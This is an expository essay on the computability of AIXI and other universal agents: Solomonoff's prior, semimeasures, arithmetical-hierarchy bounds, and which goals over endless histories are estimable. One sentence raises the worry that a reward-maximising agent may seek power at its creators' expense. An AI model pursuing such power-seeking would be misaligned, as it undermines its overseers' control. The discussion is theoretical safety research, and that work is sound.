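# Computability limits on the goals universal agents can pursue

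## What is a universal agent, and where does its goal go?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker whose beliefs give positive weight to every environment in a very wide class, such as all those a computer could simulate. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 (under the name AIξ) in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He combined two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action when the agent knows how its environment behaves, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction shows how to predict a sequence whose source is unknown. No program can compute AIXI, but it is useful as an upper limit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call it the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*.

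AIXI also features in a philosophical argument about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. If the thesis is true, a very capable agent could pursue an end that people find pointless or terrible, and more intelligence would not by itself change that end. AIXI appears to prove the thesis because its definition specifies beliefs, planning and the score to maximise separately, so it seems that any score could be used. If so, for every goal there would be an agent that pursued it with AIXI's beliefs and planning. Whether any score can be used is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the details of the definition.

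### The interaction cycle

The agent and its environment take turns. At time step t, the agent picks an action aₜ from a finite list, and the environment returns a percept eₜ. In the original model, a percept consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a predefined goal.

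A policy maps each possible history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment maps each history and action to probabilities over the next percept. Because both take the whole history as input, the setting is much more general than the usual one in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), where the latest observation contains all that the agent needs. Here the agent may see only part of what is going on, and some actions may lead into traps it cannot escape. The setting is still simplified in that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It fits a chess program well but poorly describes a machine that is part of the world it acts on.

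Since the interaction may go on forever, a plain sum of rewards can be infinite. The standard remedy is a discount function, which is a list of non-negative weights γ₁, γ₂, … with a finite sum. The agent then maximises the weighted sum of its rewards. The most common choice shrinks the weight by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, 99 per cent of the remaining weight falls within the next 44 steps. Leike also assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many actions and percepts. Under these conditions, every environment has a best policy.

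### From prediction to AIXI

Suppose first that the agent knows its true environment, μ. It can then look ahead. For each action, it lists the possible percepts with their probabilities, works out the best next action after each of them, and so on, averaging over percepts and maximising over actions. Hutter calls this agent AIμ and does not claim that it is new.

The hard case is an unknown μ. Solomonoff dealt with it for pure prediction, where the predictor does not influence what happens. Take a universal computer U, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability one half to the power n, so short programs come up far more often than long ones. The probability that the output begins with a given string x is

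$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

where |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the sum leaves out programs that merely extend one it already contains. To predict what follows x, one compares the value of M for x followed by 0 with its value for x followed by 1. Programs that disagree with the data drop out and the survivors keep their relative weights, so this is ordinary Bayesian updating with a prior that favours simple explanations.

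In theory, the method predicts very well. Leike gives a bound showing that if some program p generates the sequence, the method makes fewer than about 1.4 times |p| wrong predictions over the whole infinite sequence, where |p| is the program's length in bits. For a program of 1,000 bits, that is at most about 1,400 mistakes.

Hutter's step was to let the agent act. Each program now receives the agent's actions on a second input and prints percepts in reply, so that a program stands for an environment. The interactive version of Solomonoff's sum is the universal mixture, ξ:

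$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})\text{ begins with }e_{1:t}}2^{-|p|}$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which are not assigned probabilities. One can also write ξ as a weighted sum of environments, where each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves that environment's weight.

AIXI is the agent that plans with ξ where AIμ plans with μ. After a history h it takes an action

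$$\pi(h)\in\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\xi(e_t\mid h a_t)\Big[\gamma_t r_t+\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\xi(e_{t+1}\mid h a_t e_t a_{t+1})\big[\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\cdots\big]\Big]$$

The agent's beliefs are in ξ. The planning rule alternates "max" over the agent's choices with sums over what the environment might do. The goal is in the discounted rewards, γₜrₜ, γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ and so on.

The formula has no separate instruction to explore. As Genewein and colleagues point out, an action that reduces the agent's uncertainty already scores higher whenever the information is likely to be useful later.

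### Taking the reward out

In this first version, the reward arrives from outside, as part of the percept. Genewein and colleagues therefore count the reward function as part of the environment, so AIXI has hypotheses about what earns reward just as it has hypotheses about what causes what. Hutter intended this, because he wanted to handle the case in which the designer knows neither the environment nor the utility function in advance. Taken literally, though, the original AIXI has only one goal, a high discounted total on its reward channel. Two AIXIs working on different tasks share that goal and differ in who or what supplies the rewards. Anyone who wants to argue that AIXI can have any goal therefore needs a more flexible definition.

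Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, supply one. They replace the discounted sum with a utility function u that gives a number to each history, and define the agent's policy as

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi,\pi}\big[u(a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots)\big]$$

This is the policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's own beliefs ξ. Setting u to the discounted sum of rewards gives the original AIXI. But u may also depend on the observations alone, on the order of events, or on whether something ever happened, and the percepts need not contain a reward. From here on, "goal slot" means the position of u in this definition, with ξ and the maximisation held fixed.

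Wyeth and Hutter are motivated partly by safety. An agent that maximises reward arguably has a reason to gain power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they choose, and for alignment one might prefer a "modular and user-specifiable utility function". Others had already proposed particular replacements for reward. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, for instance, ignore reward and pursue surprise. Wyeth and Hutter's general version allows only a continuous utility function u, meaning that longer and longer opening segments of an endless history determine its value ever more precisely.

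For example, suppose an agent has two buttons, will press twice, and gives both presses equal weight. It considers two environments, A and B. A's program is one bit shorter than B's, so A gets twice the weight (2/3 versus 1/3).

| | Environment A (weight 2/3) | Environment B (weight 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Press left | lamp stays dark, reward 0.4 | lamp stays dark, reward 0.4 |
| Press right | red lamp, reward 0 | green lamp, reward 1 |

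Suppose the goal is total reward over two presses. If the agent begins with left, it learns nothing, since both environments respond the same way. Its best second press is left again, because 0.4 is more than the 1/3 it expects from right, and the total is 0.8. If it begins with right, it learns from the lamp which environment it is in. With probability 2/3 the lamp is red, and the agent then presses left for a safe 0.4. With probability 1/3 the lamp is green, and it presses right again for a total of 2. The expected total is 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 2, or about 0.93. So the agent presses right first, although left would have been better if it had only one press.

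Now suppose only the utility function changes, so that u is 1 if the red lamp never lights and 0 if it does. Pressing left twice gives an expected utility of 1. Pressing right first gives at most 1/3, because lighting the red lamp cannot be undone, so the agent presses left. Its beliefs are still 2/3 and 1/3, and it still looks two steps ahead.

This picture underlies the use of AIXI in orthogonality arguments. It works as long as we take the agent's intelligence to lie in ξ and the planning rule, rather than in the reward it earns. Shane Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence scores an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. In the example, however, the agent that avoids the red lamp collects 0.8 where the other expects 0.93, so it does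 worse by that standard even though it knows as much and plans as well.

A second difficulty with calling AIXI maximally intelligent, shown largely in Leike's thesis, is that the mixture depends on the choice of the universal computer U. Leike proves that an unlucky or adversarial choice makes the agent misbehave drastically, and he concludes that the Legg–Hutter score is entirely subjective. I take this as a reason to hold U fixed, along with the rest of the agent's beliefs, when comparing goals.

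### Programs that stop producing output

The two environments in the example always return a percept, but many of the programs in ξ do not. A program may print ten percepts and then compute forever without printing an eleventh. Suppose three programs agree with the history so far and carry 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the remaining weight. The first will print 0 next, the second will print 1, and the third will never print anything again. The next symbol is then 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, so the probabilities add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

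Such an assignment is a semimeasure, which means that the probabilities of the possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string they continue. The missing amount, 1/4 here, is the semimeasure loss at that history.

Wyeth and Hutter note that no algorithm can filter out all such programs at the start, because doing so would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this question correctly in all cases. For any program p, one can write a second program q that simulates p one step at a time, prints a 0 after each step, and prints nothing more if p halts. Then q prints forever if and only if p runs forever, so a filter that could pick out the programs that print forever would also determine whether p halts. The mixture therefore has to keep the defective programs.

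The missing probability can be interpreted in two ways. One is as the chance that the interaction ends, often called death in the literature. Histories can then be finite, so whoever specifies the goal must score finite histories too. The other interpretation is that the loss represents ignorance. Some hypotheses have stopped predicting, and the missing probability could belong to any of the continuations. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death.

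The choice of reading can change what the agent does. In an example from their paper, the agent chooses action 1 or 2 at every step and receives a matching reward of 1 or 2. Each use of action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing 1 is worth 1, while always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3 if the agent keeps the rewards it has earned and gets nothing after the interaction ends.

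The other reading requires a rule for dealing with ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, which assumes the worst continuation that the percepts allow. The smallest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every later step. This raises the value of always choosing 2 to 4/3, above that of the cautious policy, even though the rewards and probabilities are unchanged.

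One could also rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one, as Solomonoff did. But Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, and rescaling makes the beliefs harder to compute.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Everything in this area is beyond an ordinary program in some way, but the ways differ, so "harder to compute" needs a scale. In the halting problem, for example, no program can correctly answer "does p halt?" for every program p. A program can run p and report "yes" if p halts, but if p never halts, the program never answers.

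A program can still succeed in a weaker sense, by printing "no" at first and changing its answer to "yes" if p halts. After finitely many steps the answer is right and stays right, whether or not p halts, but there is no general way to tell when the answer is final. A question or quantity is limit computable if a program can make successive guesses at it that converge to the truth.

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions into levels by the "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers they need in front of a relation that a program can check. For example, "Does p halt?" means "does there exist a step k by which p has halted?", and a program can check any single k. The question needs only one "there exists", so it belongs to Σ⁰₁. Whether p runs forever needs one "for all", so it belongs to Π⁰₁. In general, Σ⁰ₙ allows n alternating quantifiers starting with "there exists", Π⁰ₙ allows n alternating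 quantifiers starting with "for all", and Δ⁰ₙ contains the questions that can be written both ways.

| Level | A question at this level | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Δ⁰₁ (computable) | Does p halt within 1,000 steps? | Answer and stop |
| Σ⁰₁ | Does p ever halt? | Confirm a "yes" |
| Π⁰₁ | Does p run forever? | Confirm a "no" |
| Δ⁰₂ (limit computable) | Does p halt while q runs forever? | Give guesses that are right from some point on |
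| Σ⁰₂ | Does p halt on only finitely many inputs? | In general, none of these |
| Π⁰₂ | Does p halt on every input? | In general, none of these |

The fourth question shows why limit computability is broader than being able to confirm a "yes" or a "no". The guess starts at "no", changes to "yes" if p halts, and goes back to "no" if q halts later. It changes at most twice, but an observer can't always tell whether it will change again.

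We can also describe the levels using oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can. With an oracle for the halting problem, a machine can decide every question in Δ⁰₂ and confirm every "yes" answer to a question in Σ⁰₂. With an oracle for Σ⁰₂, it can do the same for Δ⁰₃ and Σ⁰₃, and the pattern continues at every higher level.

Leike ranks functions with numerical values, such as probabilities and expected utilities, by how hard it is to answer "is f(x) greater than q?" for any fraction q. If the question is in Σ⁰₁, f is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approach its value from below, without necessarily giving a bound on the remaining error. Solomonoff's M is lower semicomputable because one can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one once it has printed x. The total never falls and converges to M(x), but a program that has printed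 nothing for a million steps may still print x later. M is not computable. If it were, one could compute a sequence that always goes against its predictions, but M is supposed to learn every computable sequence.

Prediction needs a ratio, the probability of a longer string divided by that of the string already seen. Both probabilities have estimates that rise, but a rise in the denominator lowers the ratio, so the ratio's estimates can move either way. Leike shows that these conditional probabilities are limit computable but no longer lower semicomputable. He also shows that leaving out all programs that stop makes the mixture harder to compute. A program prints forever if, for every n, there is a step by which it has printed n symbols, and whether this holds is a Π⁰₂ question. The filtered mixture is itself at level Π⁰₂, and for at least one choice of universal computer it is not even limit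 computable. Keeping the programs that stop makes the probabilities strange, but they can still be approximated.

Limit computability is the most important boundary in the hierarchy because an ordinary machine can approach a limit computable function, by running longer and giving better answers, but cannot approach anything higher. Leike therefore proposes that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since an ideal that nobody can approach is useless in practice. AIXI's place in the hierarchy depends on whether it must find the best action or only one that is nearly as good.

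The ranking applies to goals as well. A utility function takes a history and returns a number, so we can ask, as we did for M, whether a program can compute it, approach it from below, or reach it only in the limit. Each function in the hierarchy is defined by a finite formula, and finite formulas can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are too many utility functions to number this way, so nearly all of them lie outside every level.

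## How uncomputable is AIXI when its goal is reward?

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove upper and lower bounds on how hard AIXI is to compute with the original goal Hutter gave it, discounted reward. Leike later gave cleaner versions of the proofs in his thesis. An upper bound shows that a machine at some level of the arithmetical hierarchy, perhaps one with an oracle, can do the computation, while a lower bound shows that no weaker machine can. The upper bounds hold for every choice of the universal computer U. The only lower bound for AIXI that also holds for every U is the most basic one, that no program computes AIXI.

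### Why no program computes AIXI

The proof adapts the argument that M is not computable, which relies on a sequence that always contradicts the prediction. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces that argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

Leike and Hutter replace the sequence with an environment. They suppose that a program computes AIXI's policy, π\*, and define an environment μ that runs π\* alongside the agent. The reward is 0 until the agent first takes an action that differs from π\*, and 1 at every step from then on. Since π\* is computable by assumption, μ is too, so the universal mixture ξ gives it some positive weight w. They then place AIXI in μ.

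1. AIXI follows its own policy, so it never receives any reward.
2. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of the policy it actually follows. AIXI's estimate of its future reward therefore sinks towards 0. (Leike and Hutter scale values so that a reward of 1 at every future step is worth exactly 1.) At some point the estimate is below w.
3. Meanwhile μ has predicted every percept with certainty, so its weight is still at least w. If AIXI deviated now, μ would pay 1 forever, so by AIXI's own beliefs deviating is worth at least w.
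4. AIXI's policy is the best one by those same beliefs, so its estimate can't be lower than the value of deviating. The estimate is then both below w and at least w, which is impossible.

For example, if w is 0.001, AIXI must try something else once it expects less than 0.001 reward from carrying on. The program π\* never tries anything else, so it is not AIXI.

The only condition on U is that it gives μ some weight, which every universal computer does. The proof also holds for every way of choosing between equally good actions, but it requires the policy to be exactly optimal. An agent allowed to fall short of the best value by 0.01 could ignore an adversary of weight 0.001 forever and stay within that margin. So the proof does not rule out a program that comes within a fixed margin of the best value.

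With one more step, though, the argument rules out a single program that accepts any margin and returns a policy within it. The adversary to such a program must contain a description of the margin, but a very small margin can have a very short description ("one half to the power 1,000" takes a few words). The margin can therefore shrink much faster than the adversary's weight. Eventually the weight is larger than the margin, and the same contradiction follows.

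### From beliefs to expected reward

To find out where AIXI belongs in the hierarchy, we can build it up in stages, starting with its beliefs. Programs can approach ξ from below, just as they can approach M, but the agent needs the probability of the next percept given the history, which is a ratio. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, placed M and three variants of it in the hierarchy:

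| Version of Solomonoff's prior | Probability of a whole string | Probability of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂ |
| M, rescaled at each step to add up to one | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₂ |
| M without the programs that stop printing | Π⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃ |
| The same, rescaled | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₃ |

For prediction, then, rescaling M costs nothing, since both versions are limit computable. Removing the programs that stop costs a level.

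These placements are the best possible, although for the last two rows Leike and Hutter prove this only for specially built universal computers. Leike's thesis contains a proof, which he credits to Sterkenburg, that M's conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable. Suppose a program could approach them all from below. A second program could then start from an empty string and search for a continuation after which M gives a 0 a probability above 1/2, since it could recognise such a continuation when it found one. It would append the continuation, then a 1, and search again from there. The resulting infinite sequence is computable, so M must eventually predict it with near certainty. But M infinitely often gives the next symbol a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction.

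For the version of the mixture that excludes programs that stop, Leike and Hutter start from a question with infinitely many parts, such as whether a given program halts on every input. They write a program that prints a short code for the question and then works through the parts, printing one more 0 each time a part succeeds. It prints forever exactly when the answer is yes. They then build a universal computer that gives these programs short codes, so that their weights are large enough to detect in the filtered mixture. A program that could approximate that mixture could also approximate the answers to all such questions, which no program can do for Π⁰₂ questions in general.

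Next come values. Let h be the history before step t, and let Γₜ be the sum of the discount weights from step t onwards. One way to define the value of a policy π is

$$V^{\pi}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\ \sum_{e_t\ldots e_k}\gamma_k r_k\,\xi(e_t\ldots e_k\mid h,\,a_t\ldots a_k)$$

where π chooses the actions. Each reward rₖ counts in proportion to the probability that the interaction gets as far as step k and produces it. Leike and Hutter call this the recursive value function, because one can also write it as the next reward plus the value of what follows.

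The conditional probability in the formula makes the whole expression a ratio. The estimate of the numerator never decreases as we compute longer, because the estimates of ξ only rise, or as we look further ahead, because rewards are never negative. A program can therefore approximate the numerator from below, however far the future extends, and the same is true of the denominator. This reasoning also applies to the value of the best policy, so that value is limit computable, or Δ⁰₂. Under this definition, the infinite future adds no difficulty beyond that of conditioning on the history.

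The result depends on how Leike and Hutter define AIXI's class of environments. They include an environment if a program can approach the probability of a whole series of percepts from below. Leike points out that if they instead required this for each single percept given the history so far, the mixture of all such environments would no longer be lower semicomputable. The proof that AIXI's values are limit computable would then fail at the start.

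### Why exact ties add a level

Even after the agent has a value for each action, choosing the action with the highest value adds difficulty. Suppose a program can compute two numbers to as many decimal places as we like. If the numbers differ, enough decimals will show which is larger. But if they are equal, every decimal the program computes will match, and however many it checks, that can't rule out a difference further on.

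AIXI has the same problem one level higher. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem could compute the values of AIXI's actions to any accuracy but could not recognise an exact tie, which a machine with an oracle for Σ⁰₂ questions could do. Leike and Hutter prove that if the optimal values are Δ⁰ₙ, some optimal policy is Δ⁰ₙ₊₁. AIXI with the recursive value function is therefore Δ⁰₃.

Ties matter, even though either action would do, because the agent has to settle on one. Suppose an ordinary program keeps improving its estimates of the actions' values and always outputs the action whose estimate is currently higher. If two actions are exactly tied, the program may switch between them forever and never converge.

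Accepting an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is always within ε of the best, removes the problem. Leike and Hutter's proof rounds the values to a finite grid, but a simpler method shows why this works. The program keeps its current action until another action leads by more than ε/2, which is 0.05 when ε is 0.1.

The estimates converge, so eventually all of them stay within 0.0125 of the true values. From then on, every switch improves the true value by more than 0.025. Values lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 40 more switches. The value of the action that remains is within 0.075 of the best action's value. In a tie, the program keeps its current action.

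Small losses at many steps could still add up, but halving the margin for each later decision keeps the total within ε. Therefore, ε-optimal policies are at the same level as the values, one below exactly optimal policies. For AIXI with recursive values, that level is Δ⁰₂, so an ordinary machine can approach such a policy by running longer.

Leike and Hutter also show that the overall margin can shrink towards zero over the interaction at any computable rate. The agent's value then converges to the best achievable value, and the policy remains limit computable. They conclude that settling for ε-optimality is "not very restrictive", which seems right when the goal is reward. The agent gives up the ability to tell exact equality from a tiny difference, and it is hard to think of a task where that would matter to someone who wants reward.

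### Rewards received before the end

The recursive value function is not the one Hutter used when he defined AIXI for an endless future in his 2005 book. His version fixes an endpoint m, adds up the reward until then, weights each total by the probability of the whole history up to m, and lets m grow:

$$W^{\pi}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_t\ldots e_m}(\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m)\,\xi(e_t\ldots e_m\mid h,\,a_t\ldots a_m)$$

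This is the iterative value function. Leike describes it as the natural adaptation of how chess programs search, looking a fixed number of moves ahead and scoring the result. V and W are equal if every history continues forever with probability one. They differ when a history has some probability of ending, as in AIXI's mixture.

Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with an agent that knows its environment and has two actions. Action α brings a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β brings a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever without any further reward. The recursive value function counts the reward of 1 in full, so α is worth a hundred times as much as β. The iterative value function gives α a value of 0, because it takes a limit over ever longer histories, and after α every history with two or more percepts has probability 0. An agent using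 the iterative value function therefore takes β and gives up 99 per cent of the reward it could have had, and it would still take β if that action's reward were only a millionth.

The iterative agent in this example fails to maximise expected reward, its intended goal, because it values reward only in futures that never end. The environment from Wyeth and Hutter's paper, where each use of action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2, shows the same effect. Always choosing 2 has a recursive value of 2/3, as before. Its iterative value is 0, because the chance that the interaction lasts m steps halves with each additional step, while the total reward stays bounded.

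So "maximise discounted reward" is an incomplete goal for an agent whose beliefs are a semimeasure. The recursive definition completes it by assigning reward 0 to everything after the interaction ends. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy under a proper measure, but it can under a semimeasure, because the reward after an ending stays at 0 and surviving becomes more or less attractive by comparison. Wyeth and Hutter cite work by Martin and colleagues on an extreme case in which all rewards are negative and the agent behaves suicidally, since ending the interaction is the best result available.

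Leike and Hutter prefer recursive values because of computability, and take no position on whether an environment can really end. Moving the endpoint m further out adds reward but loses probability, so the iterative sum can rise or fall. Showing that its limit exceeds some number requires showing that for every endpoint there is a later one at which the sum exceeds that number. This takes a "for all" followed by a "there exists", which puts the iterative value at Π⁰₂, one level too high to approximate. For a fixed finite lifetime there is no limit to take, and the value drops back to Δ⁰₂. The infinite horizon raises the level only when endings wipe out earlier rewards.

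For a discounted, endless future, the bounds are as follows.

| Agent | Best policy | ε-optimal policy | Lower bound on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative values | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ | Π⁰₂-hard for some choice of U |
| AIXI, recursive values | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₁-hard for some choice of U |

The recursive row is the natural baseline for comparing goals. Its agent maximises the intended reward, and an ordinary machine with unlimited time can reach its ε-optimal policies. If a reward of 0 is always possible, the recursive row also agrees with the pessimistic rule for handling ignorance that Wyeth and Hutter study, because assuming the worst after a program stops producing output then changes nothing.

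### When the agent knows its environment

AIμ, the agent that knows its true environment μ, is much easier to compute. Leike and Hutter assume that μ is a proper measure, so its probabilities sum to one, and that the discount weights are computable. Under these conditions, ε-optimal policies are computable. An optimal policy is limit computable, because resolving exact ties between actions again raises the policy one level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

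First, if a program can approach all of μ's probabilities from below, it can also compute them. The probabilities of the possible percepts at each step add up to 1, so the program can get an upper estimate for any percept by subtracting the lower estimates for all the others from 1. It can stop when the upper and lower estimates are close enough. This method fails for a semimeasure because the total is unknown.

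The second step is to ignore rewards so distant that, after discounting, they can change the value by at most ε/2 in total. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.02, the agent needs to look only 44 steps ahead. That leaves a finite tree, which a program can search completely. With two actions and two percepts, the tree has about 3 × 10²⁶ branches at that depth, so the search is computable but very far from practical.

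Even an agent that knows its environment perfectly faces the same obstacles to computability as AIXI if that environment is a semimeasure. The general upper bounds for AIXI apply to any such environment, including ξ. Learning matters because a universal learner can't exclude the programs that stop printing, so its beliefs must be a semimeasure.

### How firm are the lower bounds?

In the table's last column, a policy is Σ⁰₁-hard if a program that could look up the policy's actions could answer every Σ⁰₁ question, including whether any given program halts. Π⁰₂-hard means the same for Π⁰₂ questions, and no limit computable policy is Π⁰₂-hard.

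To show that ε-optimal policies can be Σ⁰₁-hard, Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that imitates the ordinary mixture ξ until the observations spell out a number n in a simple code. The agent then chooses. Action α pays 1/2 at every later step. Action β pays 1 at every later step if program n halts, and otherwise the environment produces nothing more. They then define a new mixture

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac18\,\xi$$

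which still includes every environment in the class and so counts as universal. Because ν has imitated ξ perfectly up to the choice, observing the code does not shift weight between them. If program n halts, ν makes β better by 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. If it never halts, ν makes α better by the same amount. The other part of the mixture can pull the other way by at most 1/8. The difference between the two actions is therefore always at least 1/8, and any policy with a margin of 1/9 must choose β exactly when program n halts. By showing it codes and recording its choices, one could solve the halting problem.

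With iterative values, a small change to the environment raises the result to Π⁰₂. After the agent chooses β, the environment now gives a reward of 1 at each step while it works through an infinite list of checks, and it ends if a check fails. Ending cancels all earlier reward, so β is worth choosing only if every check succeeds. With recursive values, the agent would keep that reward, and a failure in the distant future would hardly matter.

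These proofs use a contrived prior that puts half of its weight on one bizarre environment, built only to encode hard questions in rewards. They show that some universal computers make AIXI this hard to compute, but leave open whether more ordinary ones do. We can't simply restrict the question to ordinary ones, because there is no accepted definition of a natural universal computer. Leike recounts a 2010 attempt by Müller, who considered how likely universal machines are to simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists.

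Leike and Hutter's abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove less than that. They prove this only for the iterative version with a discounted endless future, and only for specially built universal computers. For the recursive version they prove Σ⁰₁-hardness, which a limit computable policy can satisfy. Leike's thesis repeats the general claim even though it uses recursive values by default. As far as these proofs go, a best policy for recursive AIXI could still be limit computable for every U. All that is certain for every U is that no program computes a best policy.

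Leike and Hutter also have stronger results about exact optimality in specially built known environments, but these depend on how the agent breaks ties. In one of them, action β yields reward 1 at every step, and α does equally well only if an infinite list of conditions all hold. The agent prefers α in a tie, so it takes α exactly when they all hold, and its policy is Π⁰₂-hard. If it preferred β instead, a one-line program that always takes β would be optimal, since no action yields more than 1 at every step. The theorem is correct, but this trivial policy gets as much reward as the hard one. The results about ε-optimal policies do not depend on tie-breaking, because the values of the actions there differ by more than ε.

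### Must an ideal agent be limit computable?

Leike's standard that an ideal agent must be limit computable already appears in his 2015 papers with Hutter. ε-optimal AIXI with recursive values meets this standard, but iterative AIXI does not for at least some choices of U.

Limit computability is a weak guarantee of usefulness. In general, no program can compute a bound on how long the guesses at a limit computable policy take to settle. If one could, we would know when to stop guessing, and the policy would be computable. It is therefore unclear how useful the guarantee is to an agent that must act by a deadline.

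*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors that are close to the universal mixture on average, with sequences weighted by the mixture itself. In the worst case, their total error in a particular environment can grow exponentially with the length of that environment's shortest description, so ten more bits of description can mean roughly a thousand times more error. Complex environments have so little weight in the average that an approximation can predict them badly and still be close to the mixture on average. The result concerns prediction only, but AIXI plans with the same kind of mixture.

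Limit computability also doesn't make an agent a good ideal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts how a bad prior can keep AIXI following a poor policy indefinitely if that policy earns enough reward, and notes that added exploration can help. Leike and Hutter construct a limit computable agent with extra exploration, borrowed from knowledge-seeking agents, whose performance, averaged over time, approaches the best possible. AIXI has no such guarantee, but limit computability does not help us choose between the two.

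In Putnam's argument, as Sterkenburg presents it, a method of prediction must be computable to count as a method at all, so limit computability is not enough. Sterkenburg considers the natural reply that we should look for the best available method, since we can't expect to succeed where every available method fails. A mixture of all computable predictors does nearly as well as each of them on every sequence, but it is not computable and so is not available. Allowing limit computable methods would not solve this, because the same diagonal argument, carried out with a halting oracle, shows that no limit computable predictor can learn every limit computable sequence. An agent that learns every sequence in either class therefore cannot belong to that class.

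However, the standard is too strict if it is meant to cover every use of an ideal. With a fixed lifetime of a thousand steps, or a million, iterative AIXI has ε-optimal policies that are limit computable, and one can study how they change as the lifetime grows. This work can still be useful even though, for some choices of U, the endless version's ε-optimal policies are not limit computable. An ideal can also set an upper limit on performance. Genewein and colleagues call the incomputability of AIXI and of the Legg–Hutter score the "big crux", but they still treat the score as something that better algorithms, with more computing power and data, can raise. None of those algorithms can score higher than AIXI, whether or not any of them can approach its policy.

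Leike and Hutter's standard is convincing as a minimum requirement for an ideal that engineers are supposed to approximate directly. They give no reason to apply it to an ideal that only defines optimal behaviour or marks the most an agent could achieve.

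## Which goals over an endless future have a best policy?

When the goal is discounted reward, AIXI always has a best policy, but finding it is difficult. With other utility functions, a goal over an endless future can fail in three ways. There may be no best policy. There may be a best policy that no algorithm can find, even from a complete description of the environment. Or an agent that starts out ignorant may be unable to guarantee, after any fixed amount of experience, that it is close to the best. A goal can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. For example, "Never light the red lamp" has a best policy in every environment, yet no agent can learn it with the usual guarantee.

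### Scoring a history that never ends

No machine can read an endless history to the end, so computing its utility has to mean approximating it ever more closely. The machine reads the history step by step and keeps printing a lower and an upper bound on the utility. The lower bounds never fall, the upper bounds never rise, and the gap between them shrinks to zero. Wyeth and Hutter call such a utility function estimable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) uses an equivalent definition, in which the machine prints a list of fractions, the n-th within 2⁻ⁿ of the true value.

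Discounted reward passes this test. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted reward so far is a lower bound on the total, and adding the weight of all remaining steps gives an upper bound. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap between the bounds after 44 steps is under 1 per cent of the total weight.

The goal "the red lamp never lights" does not pass the test, because the upper bound stays at 1 and the lower bound at 0 no matter how long the lamp has been dark.

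Any utility function that a machine can compute in this sense is continuous. Suppose the machine has read n steps of a history and its bounds are within ε of each other. Because it has read only those steps, it would print the same bounds for every history that begins with them, so the utilities of all these histories lie within ε of one another. Such an n exists for every history and every ε > 0, so the utility function is continuous.

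Not every continuous utility function is computable. Let u add 2⁻ᵗ for each step t at which the agent presses a button, but only if program number t halts. Steps after the n-th can add at most 2⁻ⁿ in total, so u is continuous, but computing it would solve the halting problem.

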